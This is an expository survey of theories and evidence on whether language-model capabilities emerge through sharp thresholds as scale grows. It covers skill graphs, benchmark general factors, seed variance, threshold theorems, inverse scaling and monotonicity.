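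Combining skills has become much easier for the largest models. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tested models on tasks that mix skills to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a few points as the mixture became more varied, while smaller models lost more. But every frontier model was 4% to 10% less accurate on a skill inside a mixed task than on the same skill alone. Researchers still use Skill-Mix for small models. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a model with about 3 billion parameters learned two logical skills separately, each through a new token, and could then use both in one text without training on them together.

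None of these experiments varied scale finely enough to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. The choice between the theories therefore rests mainly on their assumptions:

| Theory | What is random | How the model learns | What has to grow | Type of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Goyal | Each text draws k skills independently | No account of learning; a scaling law sets the share of mistakes, which may fall on any texts | Parameters and data | None; the size of combination mastered doubles with each tenfold scale-up |
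| Liao and colleagues | Each text has a Poisson number of skills, all equally common | Peeling: a text teaches a skill if it is the only unknown one | Training texts per skill | A sudden drop in error if texts average more than 2.72 skills; otherwise a smooth decline |
| Nayak and Varshney | Links between texts and concepts, and links between skills in each layer | Peeling for concepts; prerequisites for skills | Parameters and data, in equal proportion | A giant component in each layer, giving a near-step for one layer and a smooth rise or several plateaus for a mixture |

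## Are skills learned independently of one another?

The theorem of Friedgut and Kalai requires each component to be on or off independently of the others. For language models, independence could mean that the skills a text requires are drawn separately, as the skill-graph theories assume. A text about tax law would then be no more likely than any other to require arithmetic. Independence could also mean that training runs acquire skills independently. Among many runs of the same scale with different seeds, those that learned one skill would then be no more likely than the rest to have learned another. A threshold theorem that treats skills as components and seeds as random draws needs this second kind of independence.

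### A general factor in benchmark scores

Most of the published evidence compares different models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general ability. His work led to factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. In principal component analysis, a related method, the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between test-takers. With ten unrelated tests, the first component would capture little more than a tenth of the variance.

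On benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, a single factor captures far more of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance among 591 models, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) has the largest sample, with 4,395 openly available models tested on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the puzzle sets had in common.

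The figure varies with the choice of tests and models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a more varied set of tests, including office work, computer use and video, and its first component captures about half of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. Krakauer links this fall to models that specialise in reasoning, but the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

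A single factor does not fully explain benchmark scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that one general factor fits the scores well, but some pairs of benchmarks remain correlated after accounting for it. For example, models that do better than it predicts on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tend to do worse than it predicts on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Epoch AI's second component, which is barely distinguishable from noise, separates models that are good at long practical tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

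### Different models are not different seeds

None of this shows that skills depend on one another in the sense that matters for a threshold theorem. Suppose that small models learn each skill with probability 0.1 and large models with probability 0.9, and that skills are learned independently within each size. In a sample with equal numbers of small and large models, any two skills have a correlation of 0.64, because a model that has one skill is more likely to be large. A factor analysis of this sample would find a strong general factor, although the skills are independent at each scale.

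Real samples mix models from different years. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database, and warns that benchmarks whose results span many years of releases tend to show higher correlations. This is because models from 2019 and 2025 rank in the same order on almost any test.

Kearns tried to remove the effect of model size by fitting a curve to each puzzle set that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlating the residuals. The average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, though the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. But models with the same number of parameters still differ in their training data, length of training and design, and the number of parameters alone predicted scores poorly, with the 19 curves explaining between 12% and 52% of the variance. The remaining correlation could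 therefore come entirely from other differences that developers chose, rather than from chance.

### What happens across seeds

The right comparison is between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, made this comparison, though with image classifiers. He trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, 60,000 times in each of four set-ups. If a network's errors on different test pictures are independent, the spread in total accuracy across runs can be calculated from the error rate on each picture. For runs that made 64 passes through the training data, this calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. Individual pairs of pictures also fit independence. In one pair, 36.2% of runs got the first picture right and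 60.7% the second. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

Shorter training gave a different result. After four passes, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs would be 0.22 points if the pictures were independent, but it was 0.56. A shared factor that raised or lowered a run's accuracy on all pictures together, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, would explain the excess. After 64 passes, the same calculation gives the shared factor a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Runs near the threshold of a capability are still acquiring it, so the short runs may be the better guide to how they behave.

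For language models, the samples of runs are much smaller. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, even though different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. Many small, separate chance effects would produce roughly this pattern, because they cancel in the total. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. They were the only runs in which the loss suddenly spiked during training. Such a spike is a shared factor, because it can affect many skills in the same run.

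*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) provides a clearer case. It fine-tuned pretrained vision models to judge whether two shapes are the same, then tested them on three sets of images unlike the training images. For two combinations of model and training set, most of the five seeds did well on all three tests, while one or two did much worse on all three. Every run began with identical parameters, so only the order of the training data can have made the difference. The three tests arguably measure one skill in three settings, which makes the result weaker evidence about separate skills. But it does show that chance can decide whether a network finds a general solution, which then affects its performance on all three tests.

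### Threshold theorems that allow dependence

Sharp thresholds can be proved without assuming independence. *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures* (Graham and Grimmett, 2005) proves a version of the Friedgut–Kalai result for positively dependent components, meaning that turning components on never makes another one less likely to be on. It assumes that every combination of on and off components has positive probability. As before, the property must be monotone and have transitive symmetry, but the probabilities must now have the same symmetry too.

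A further condition concerns the way p enters. Graham and Grimmett start from one fixed distribution, which describes the system at p = 1/2, and obtain the others by reweighting it:

probability at p ∝ (probability at 1/2) × p^(number on) × (1 − p)^(number off)

Under these conditions, with v standing for the variance of a single component's state, the slope satisfies:

f′(p) ≥ c × v/(p(1 − p)) × ln N × (the smaller of f(p) and 1 − f(p))

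For independent components, v equals p(1 − p), and the bound has the same form as before. If the components are dependent, the window is still at most of order 1/ln N as long as v does not become very small.

The proof turns the dependent system into an independent one. It assigns each component an independent random number between 0 and 1, then decides one at a time whether each component is on. A component is on if its number is high enough, and the cutoff depends on the components already decided. Because the dependence is positive, having more components on can only lower the cutoff for the next. Raising any of the numbers therefore never turns a component off, so the property is monotone in these numbers, and an existing theorem for independent variables applies.

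Influence needs a new definition here. Graham and Grimmett define a component's influence as the probability of the property when that component is on minus its probability when the component is off. In their example, a hidden coin flip sets every component's chance of being on to either 1/3 or 2/3. Each component is then drawn separately, and the property is that more than half are on. In a large system, a single component almost never decides the outcome, so its influence under the old definition is close to zero. Under the new one, its influence is about 1/3, because seeing that the component is on is evidence about the coin.

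The standard application is the random-cluster model from statistical physics, in which edges of a graph depend on one another to a degree set by a number q. An edge is present with probability p if other edges connect its two ends, and with probability p/(p + q(1 − p)) if they don't, which is lower when q is above 1. At q = 1 the edges are independent. For q above 1, Graham and Grimmett's bound on the slope is weaker by a factor of q, so the guaranteed window is q times as wide but still shrinks as the system grows. Aran Raoufi, Vincent Tassion and Duminil-Copin later extended the algorithmic method, which needs no symmetry, to the same class of distributions.

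Skills may not meet the condition of positive dependence, because a single trade-off anywhere in the system would violate it. The negative link between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA and the slightly negative pairs in Kearns's data hint at such trade-offs, although both come from comparisons between models. The reweighting condition is easier to overlook and affects the outcome more.

### A shared random factor

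Suppose a capability requires any 5,000 of 10,000 skills, and a training run learns each skill independently with probability p. When p is near one half, the share of skills learned has a standard deviation of √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005. The middle 90% of a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the chance of having the capability climbs from 5% to 95% as p increases by about 0.016.

Now suppose that runs also differ by chance, perhaps because the order of the data suits some better than others. A run's probability of learning each skill is then p plus a random amount that is the same for all its skills and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the share learned becomes √(0.1² + 0.005²), which is almost exactly 0.1, and the window widens to 0.33. Adding skills barely narrows it. Even with a million skills, the window stays at 0.33, whereas it would be 0.0016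 if the draws were independent. The threshold is therefore coarse, and the capability might appear at p = 0.35 in one run and at p = 0.65 in another.

The twentyfold widening in the example comes from a correlation of only 0.04 between any two skills, which would be hard to notice when comparing a few skills across a few dozen runs. As the number of skills grows, independent variation averages out but shared variation does not, so shared variation begins to dominate once the correlation exceeds about one divided by the number of skills, or 0.0001 here.

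It is easier to detect in the total. Luck with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make runs typically differ by a thousand skills or more, and ten seeds should be enough to reveal that. The consistent accuracies that van der Wal and colleagues found are evidence against so large a factor in ordinary runs, at least in small language models. A shared factor as large as the one in Jordan's short runs, about 0.005 on this scale, would widen the window only from 0.016 to 0.023. (The comparison is loose, since test pictures are not skills.)

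Suppose instead that one run in five goes wrong in a way that lowers its probability of learning each skill by 0.2. As p passes 0.5, the chance of having the capability climbs steeply to 80%. It stays there until p is close to 0.7, where the affected runs' probability nears 0.5, and then climbs steeply again. Both climbs are as abrupt as with independent skills, but p must rise by about 0.21 to take the chance from 5% to 95%.

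Luck of this kind satisfies Graham and Grimmett's condition of positive dependence, but their theorem doesn't apply. The theorem assumes that changing p reweights a fixed probability distribution, whereas here raising p shifts every run's chances upwards by the same amount and leaves the spread of luck between runs unchanged.

### When dependence makes the change more abrupt

With reweighting, the same correlations have the opposite effect. Suppose the distribution at p = 1/2 is the one just described, including the shared luck, and p is then raised slightly using Graham and Grimmett's formula. The formula multiplies the relative probability of each outcome by p/(1 − p) for every skill that is on. At p = 0.5004 this factor is only 1.0016, but if one outcome has a thousand more skills than another, its relative probability grows by an extra factor of 1.0016 to the power 1,000, or about 5.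 Because skills rise and fall together, outcomes that differ by a thousand skills are common, so this small increase in p moves most of the probability to outcomes with more skills.

| How the skills of a run vary | Window with 10,000 skills | Window with 1,000,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| With shared luck; p shifts every run equally | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| With the same shared luck at p = 1/2; p reweights outcomes | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |

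Reweighting is natural when the components act on one another, as atoms do in a magnet. A weak outside field pushes each atom slightly, and each atom that turns pulls on its neighbours. Similarly, in a network, each skill would make others easier to learn, as in the peeling process, so the effect of a small increase in scale would spread from skill to skill. Shifting fits better if the common cause lies outside the skills, as with a spike in the loss, and increasing scale does not make it rarer.

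Dependence can also turn a continuous change into a jump. In the random-cluster model on a square grid, the share of the grid in the infinite cluster grows continuously from zero when the edges are independent (q = 1). Raising q above 1 makes the edges more dependent. Duminil-Copin and several colleagues proved that the growth remains continuous for q up to 4, and that for any q above 4 the share jumps from zero to a positive value.

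There is some sign that models learn different skills at the same time during training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that models of all five sizes begin to give non-random answers at around 1,000 steps, after about two billion tokens. Earlier studies had found that several internal mechanisms form between two and ten billion tokens, regardless of model size, including induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. The random seed does not seem to change the timing much, whereas a large element of luck shared across skills would make the timing vary from seed to seed. But the accuracy tests near this point were at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, so they could not show whether the abilities arrived within a few steps of one another or were spread over a thousand. The evidence also concerns timing within training, so it does not show whether skills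 appear together as models are scaled up.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor, one "deep" and one "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

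The distinction matters for thresholds. If one ability governs many skills and has nearly the same value in every run of a given scale, random variation between runs will not widen the threshold, and skills of similar difficulty will appear together. If benchmarks rise together only because budgets do, learning one skill does not help a model learn the others, and only the timing of investment makes the skills appear together. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Even a large set of runs at a single scale would not fully settle the matter, since the last two rows of the table describe identical distributions at p = 1/2. Only runs at several scales could show whether increasing scale merely shifts the distribution or also tips it from one side to the other.

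### Skills that form communities

Dependence can also come from the structure of the graph. If texts about law mostly require one set of skills and texts about chemistry another, the skill graph has communities, which are groups of nodes with many connections inside them and few between them. The edges can still be present or absent independently of one another.

Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2018), in *Smeared phase transitions in percolation on real complex networks*, studied how this affects the emergence of a giant component. They kept each edge of a network with probability p and measured three quantities that should all peak at the critical value of p: the fluctuations in the size of the largest cluster, the average size of the other clusters, and the size of the second largest cluster. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes and an average of ten edges per node, all three peaked together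 at p = 1/10, as the theory predicts. In four real networks, including two power grids and a network of company directors, the peaks were broad and often fell at different values of p, and some quantities peaked more than once.

Hébert-Dufresne and Allard explain this as a series of separate transitions that together look like one smeared transition. They reproduced it in artificial networks, one of which has a dense core of 51 nodes within a sparse periphery of 1,001. On its own, the core would form a large cluster at a p of about 0.13, and the periphery at 1/3. As p rises, the core connects first and links to some of the nodes around it. The rest of the periphery connects later.

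This kind of smearing spreads out the growth of the largest cluster but, unlike shared luck, it need not make one random draw differ from the next. Each community can have its own narrow threshold, at nearly the same p in every draw. In a language model, a capability that relies on one community of skills could then appear abruptly and predictably, while an average over many subjects rose in steps or a long slope. Nayak and Varshney's layers of skills lead to a similar pattern.

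Whether the smearing persists in large systems depends on how they grow. In the artificial networks, it persisted only when all the communities grew together. When only the largest community grew, or when the network gained more small communities of a fixed size, the differences between nodes faded and the transition became clean. Hébert-Dufresne and Allard point out that we can't tell which case applies to a real network, because nobody knows whether a power grid of twice the size would have a core twice as large or two cores.

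The same uncertainty applies to skills, and there is only modest evidence that they form communities. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The difference is small, though the wide range of release dates inflates both figures and may hide some of the structure. Kearns found more structure when he modelled scores as S-shaped functions of ability and included model size. He then found three factors instead of a single dominant one, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

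Communities also make it harder to use the largest cluster as a measure of what a system can do. Hébert-Dufresne and Allard took two dense groups of 201 nodes and joined each by one edge to a sparse group of 1,101. At low p, the largest cluster lies in one of the dense groups. As p rises, a larger one forms in the sparse group, and nodes in the dense groups become less likely to belong to the largest cluster, even though they have lost no connections.

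## Does more scale or more skill ever make a model worse?

In that last network, belonging to the largest cluster is not a monotone property, and capabilities may not always be monotone either.

A capability normally becomes steadily more likely as training runs grow only if two conditions hold. The first is monotonicity, which means that learning more never destroys the capability. The second is that p, the chance of learning each piece, never falls as runs grow. Either condition can fail without the other, though people often merge them into the claim that bigger is better. The threshold theorems assume only monotonicity and don't specify how scale affects p. If p falls with scale, even a monotone capability becomes less likely in larger models, and a sharp threshold makes it disappear abruptly.

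### Harder text in the peeling process

Whether a property is monotone depends on what counts as a component. In Liao and colleagues' peeling process, the components can be the training texts. Adding a text never removes a learned skill, so any capability that consists of having certain skills is monotone in the texts.

The components can also be the edges of the skill graph, each of which adds one skill to what a text requires. Adding edges can reduce how much the learner learns. Suppose only one text uses skill A, and it requires nothing else. The learner learns A from it. If an extra edge makes that text also require a second unknown skill, B, the learner learns neither skill from it.

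On average, the learner also needs more training texts when each text contains more skills. As the average number of skills per text rises from three to five, the threshold rises from about 1 training text per skill to about 2.5. This is because the cascade starts from texts that contain exactly one skill, and these become rare as texts contain more skills.

Up to a point, though, texts that combine more skills help. With two training texts per skill, the peeling equation gives a test error of 17% when texts average one skill, 4% with two, 0.8% with three and 0.1% with four, because each skill appears in more texts. At about 4.6 skills per text, the error jumps to 97%. Arora and Goyal's conclusion that complex text teaches skills more effectively holds in this model only below that point. A developer who made the training text harder without adding more of it could cross the threshold and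 make the model worse. Real training data mixes easy and hard text, which makes a jump this large unlikely.

### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Larger models sometimes do worse on a task than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. The best-known early examples came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks that began in 2022 and identified 11. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its expected value. The prompt includes worked examples whose answers are correct but misleading, and in the test question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Models scored around chance until training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, and then fell below chance.

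In 2023 Jason Wei and colleagues tested even larger models on the prize-winning tasks. On most of the tasks, performance followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then recovering as the models grew.

A U-shape can arise even if larger models are more likely to learn every skill. Let a be the chance that a model has learned to follow the misleading pattern, and b the chance that it has learned to work out expected values and ignore the pattern. A model with neither skill guesses, and is right half the time. If the skills are independent, the chance of a correct answer is b + 0.5(1 − a)(1 − b). This is 50% for a small model with a = b = 0, 15% when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and 95% when a = 0.99 and b = 0.95. Accuracy falls at first, even though both skills become more common, because the capability is not monotone in the skills. A model that learns only the misleading pattern goes from guessing to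 always answering wrongly.

The organisers had chosen their tasks to expose failures. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, instead looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. They compared 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions, sorted by type. A smaller model beat a larger one from the same family by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. On a jigsaw puzzle task, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 32 billion scored 62%. Scores rarely fell steadily as models got larger. In the families and question types where a reversal occurred, 87% of the curves went both up and down.

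Some of these reversals are surely due to chance. Only 133 of the 375 pass a conventional significance test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Each model also comes from a single training run. If the chance of acquiring a skill rises from 60% at one size to 70% at the next, the smaller model will have the skill and the larger one will lack it in 18% of such pairs. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 13 question types on which reversals appeared in at least three of the four families. But even there, size may not be the cause, because models in a family can also differ in training data and how they process images.

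A larger model may also have an ability that it doesn't show on a test. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. When Hakim asked seven models to answer the same 115 problems briefly, the larger models' accuracy rose by 26 points, and the gap between the larger and smaller models shrank from 44 points to 15. The larger models moved ahead on mathematics and science problems.

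Part of that gain is probably an artefact of selection. Hakim chose problems that large models tended to get wrong, so almost any change of wording would have given the models another chance to answer correctly. But selection can't explain all of the gain, because Hakim chose the reading-comprehension problems the same way and the gap on those did not shrink. So at least some inverse scaling seems to come from long-winded answers rather than missing knowledge.

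### A capability that wider networks reach less often

Comparisons between released models can't show whether larger runs are less likely to acquire a capability, because that requires training each size with many random seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with small networks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In one of their tasks, counting, the network is given two numbers and must write out every whole number from the first to the second. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is then tested on sequences of 60. They used 250 seeds at each size.

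As four-layer networks got wider, their mean accuracy at counting beyond their training length fell and then recovered. But among the runs that scored at least 50%, mean accuracy rose throughout. The U-shape came from the share of runs that reached 50%, which also fell and then rose. If we count a network as having the capability when it scores at least 50%, that share is the probability of the capability, so the probability fell at first as the networks got wider.

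This is the cleanest evidence that a capability can become less likely with scale, since only the width and the seeds varied. It doesn't show why, but wider networks might have been less likely to learn something the task requires, or more likely to learn a shortcut that works for up to 30 numbers but fails for more. In the second case, the capability would not be monotone in what the network learns.

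Even in networks this small, the effect of scale also depends on whether depth or width increases. When Zhao and colleagues added layers and kept the width fixed, mean accuracy rose as usual. Single-layer networks failed on the longer sequences at every width, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

Abilities can also fade within a single training run. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data that the networks could predict using either examples in the prompt or facts stored in their parameters. The ability to use the prompt appeared first. With further training, the networks lost this ability and relied on the stored facts instead, while the training loss kept falling. Both strategies gave correct predictions, so training did not penalize the networks for losing the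 first.

### A stronger model that guesses more

A case from October 2026 concerns skill more than scale, because a stronger model is not necessarily a larger one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google's model scored nine points higher on the firm's overall index than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. But on the firm's test of factual knowledge, Carbon had a higher "hallucination rate". Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 11%, against 4% for Argon. On the rest, the models declined to answer or were only partly right.

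Carbon also answered more questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, Argon got 48 right and about 2 wrong, while Carbon got 58 right and 4 or 5 wrong. The firm's combined score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose from 46 to 54. Whether the newer model is better depends on the pass mark. Carbon gained the capability "answers at least half of the questions correctly" but lost the capability "gives wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions it can't get right".

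Both figures were measured at "high" effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), this was the highest setting that Argon offered. The two models' settings match in name, but the choice of setting affects the result. In the firm's results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the knowledge test, Carbon at medium effort also has a hallucination rate of 4%. Carbon can therefore still hold back from answering, though it does so less often when it reasons for longer. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, so holding back doesn't require a large model.

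More reasoning effort can lower accuracy too. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort on a test of reasoning about long professional documents. It scored 28.0% at "xhigh", the setting above, even though its overall index was a point higher at that setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A single pair of scores could be noise, but in 2025 work cited by Saxena and colleagues, Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning reduces accuracy.

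### A theorem for almost monotone properties

Lifshitz (2018) proved in *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* that the threshold theorems still hold when there are occasional exceptions. The theorems would apply to very little if exceptions like these made them useless.

The definition compares a system with an enlarged copy of itself. Take two probabilities, q < p. Draw a system x in which each component is on with probability q, independently of the others. Then turn on each remaining component with probability (p − q)/(1 − q) to get a larger system y, in which each component is on with probability p. The property is almost monotone between q and p if

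P(x has the property and y lacks it) < δ

for a small number δ. If the property is monotone, this probability is zero.

The theorem also replaces transitive symmetry with a weaker condition. The theorem applies when q and p lie between ε and 1 − ε and are more than ε apart, where ε is a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. The weaker condition is that fixing the states of any 1/δ components changes the property's probability at q by less than δ, where δ depends only on ε. Lifshitz showed that if a property meets this condition and is almost monotone between q and p, its probability is either below ε at q or above 1 − ε at p.

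The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the property has a fair chance of holding at q and a fair chance of failing at p. If no small group of components matters much, there is also a fair chance that x has the property and y lacks it in the same pair. Almost monotonicity rules this out.

The theorem gives no useful value for δ, and Lifshitz notes that Friedgut and Kalai's bound on the window is better where it applies. The theorem still assumes independence and does not cover sparse systems.

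The definition also rules out testing the assumption by comparing separately trained models. If two runs of different sizes each have a capability with probability one half, then in a quarter of all pairs the smaller model will have it and the larger will lack it, even if the capability is perfectly monotone. Reversals like those that Saxena and colleagues counted therefore don't measure δ. The right test compares a network with the same network after it has learned more. Continuing a single training run comes closest, but a run can also forget things, and then the later network no longer contains everything in the earlier one.

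### Scores with more than two values

Most tests give a score rather than a pass or fail. Lifshitz's theorem also covers scores between 0 and 1, but it then requires the average of (score of x) × (1 − score of y) to be below δ, which is a much harder condition to meet. For example, if the score is the share of skills a model has learned, more skills never lower it and no small group of skills affects it much. But at q = 0.4 and p = 0.6, the average of the product is about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is too large for the theorem to apply. The average score instead rises in a straight line with p.

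With the same score, every pass mark has a sharp threshold. In a large system, the probability of having at least 30% of the skills jumps from near 0 to near 1 around p = 0.3, and the probability of having at least 60% does the same around p = 0.6. The average score can still be smooth, as long as the thresholds fall in different places.

Other outcomes are categories with no order. Suppose that each edge of a complete graph is independently coloured red, green or blue, and the outcome is the colour with the largest clique. A clique is a set of nodes all joined to one another in the same colour. Kalai and Mossel extended the threshold theorem to outcomes of this kind. Monotonicity now means that recolouring edges red can never change the outcome from red to another colour, and likewise for green and blue. They proved that if the outcome also has transitive symmetry, one colour is almost certain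 to be the outcome for nearly every mix of the three probabilities. For N edges, the share of mixes that give a colour a chance between 5% and 95% is at most a constant times ln ln N / ln N. *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (Lepsveridze and Lin, 2025) improved this bound to a constant divided by ln N, which is the best possible rate.

This version could describe a network that learns one of several rules, where each training example favours one of them. If the assumptions held, nearly all seeds would learn the same rule for most mixes of examples. But in an experiment on English grammar, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds learned the correct rule and others a simpler wrong one, across quite different mixes. So either at least one assumption fails in that experiment, or the effective number of components is small.

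### Properties that appear and then vanish

A property that is far from monotone can disappear as well as appear. One example in G(n,p) is having a lone pair, which is two nodes joined to each other and to nothing else. The first edge always creates one. The expected number of lone pairs is about (n²p/2) × e^(−2np), which grows with p at first and then falls quickly as other edges attach to the pairs. In a graph of a million nodes, the probability that any lone pair remains falls from 95% to 5% as the average number of edges per node rises from about 7 to about 9. The property appears with a coarse threshold, at p of order 1/n², and disappears with a sharp one, near ln n/(2n).

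A symmetric property can appear and disappear repeatedly as p increases. For example, a property could hold only when the share of components that are on falls in the second, fourth, sixth, eighth or tenth of ten equal bands between 0 and 1. In a large system, its probability would jump between nearly 0 and nearly 1 nine times as p increases. A capability of this kind could be absent from every model tested so far and present in the next, or the reverse. The U-shaped curves are a mild version, with one fall and one recovery.

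### Which capabilities are close enough to monotone?

Knowledge and skills are the abilities least likely to get worse as a model gains scale or learns more. A model that can prove a theorem or write a working program rarely loses that ability by learning an unrelated fact. Overall benchmark scores fit this pattern. Saxena and colleagues found that the largest model in each family had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy on most benchmarks, even though it did worse than smaller models on particular types of question.

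Monotonicity is least plausible for tasks that require a model not to do something, such as guessing, following a misleading pattern, or writing at length when a short answer would do. Each new skill gives the model another way to fail these tasks. Success depends on the balance between skills, which can shift in either direction as the skills improve.

The choice of measurement can also bring a capability closer to monotone. Hakim's larger models and Gemini 4 Carbon both behaved differently under another instruction or setting. A test that counts the best result over several prompts and effort settings removes many of these reversals, because a failure under one setting no longer hides a success under another. Such a test suits questions about what a model could do, including whether it could do something dangerous. When the question is what the model will do by default, such as how often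 it makes up an answer, the test should measure the reversals too, and a theorem that assumes monotonicity is a poor guide.

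## Are the skills behind a capability interchangeable?

Friedgut and Kalai's theorem also assumes transitive symmetry. If the components are skills, any skill must be able to take the place of any other without affecting the capability. Carrying a digit in addition would then matter exactly as much as knowing the rules of cricket, and real skills are plainly not this equal. But the proof uses symmetry only to keep a few components from deciding the outcome, so the question is how unequal the skills can be before the threshold stops being sharp.

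### Capabilities that hinge on a few skills

In the extreme case, a capability needs only one particular skill. Its probability is then p, the chance that a training run learns that skill, so it rises from 5% to 95% over a window 0.9 wide. A capability that needs ten particular skills has probability p¹⁰, which reaches 5% at p = 0.74 and 95% at p = 0.995. This window is narrower, but neither window changes with the number of other skills the model has. As Lifshitz notes, any monotone property that depends on a bounded number of components has a coarse threshold.

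A single skill can also prevent a sharp threshold, even when the capability depends on thousands of others. In an example adapted from Lifshitz, a capability requires 60% of a large set of skills, or only 40% if the model has also learned to check its own work. When p is below 0.4, almost no run has the capability. Just above 0.4, only runs in which the model learned to check its work have it, so its probability jumps to 40%. The probability then rises with p to 60%, and jumps to nearly 100% as p passes 0.6. Adding more skills makes both jumps steeper but doesn't bring them closer together.

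A capability that depends on one skill could still appear suddenly as training runs grow, because the chance of learning that skill might jump from near 0 to near 1 at some scale. But the explanation would then lie in how a network learns that skill, not in theorems about combining many skills.

### What a coarse threshold implies

Mathematicians have also studied the converse, which is whether a coarse threshold always means that a few components are responsible. They start from the relative slope, p × f′(p), which measures how fast the probability rises for a given percentage increase in p. If a threshold is coarse, the relative slope must be modest somewhere in the window. At the critical value, the relative slope for containing a triangle is about 1.04, however large the graph, while for connectivity it is about 0.35 ln n, which grows without limit.

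Friedgut proved in 1998 that, when p stays away from 0 and 1, if the probability of a monotone property rises slowly, then at some p in the window a bounded number of components almost always determine whether the property holds. In the example with two jumps, the ability to check work determines the outcome at every p between 0.4 and 0.6.

This fails when p is close to zero. Suppose each of n components is on with probability 1/n, and the property is that at least one is on. The property holds with probability about 63% and has a coarse threshold, yet no small group of components decides the outcome, because any of the n might be the one that is on. But turning on a small set, here a single component, is enough to guarantee the property. Friedgut's 1999 theorem describes the same pattern, where the small sets are small graphs such as triangles.

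Bourgain's appendix to that paper covers any monotone property of independent components, with or without symmetry, provided that p is small and the relative slope is bounded. As Bal states the conclusion, either the components that are on have a noticeable chance of including a small set that guarantees the property by itself, or turning on all the components in some small set makes the property noticeably more likely without guaranteeing it. The size of these sets is proportional to the bound on the slope and doesn't depend on the number of components.

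Hatami (2010), in *A Structure Theorem for Boolean Functions with Small Total Influences*, strengthened the second alternative for monotone properties. If p is at most 1/2 and the total influence is bounded, turning on some bounded set of components makes a monotone property as close to certain as desired. This can fail for properties that are not monotone. Hatami's counterexample again uses n components that are each on with probability 1/n, and the property is that an even number of them are on. The total influence is at most 2, but fixing any bounded set of components leaves the property's probability between about 18% and 82%.

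Applied to skills, these theorems describe two ways a threshold can be coarse. A few skills may be decisive, or there may be many routes to the capability that each need only a few skills. Swapping "on" and "off" gives a matching result for p above 1/2. If total influence is small in that range, there is a bounded set of skills whose absence almost guarantees failure.

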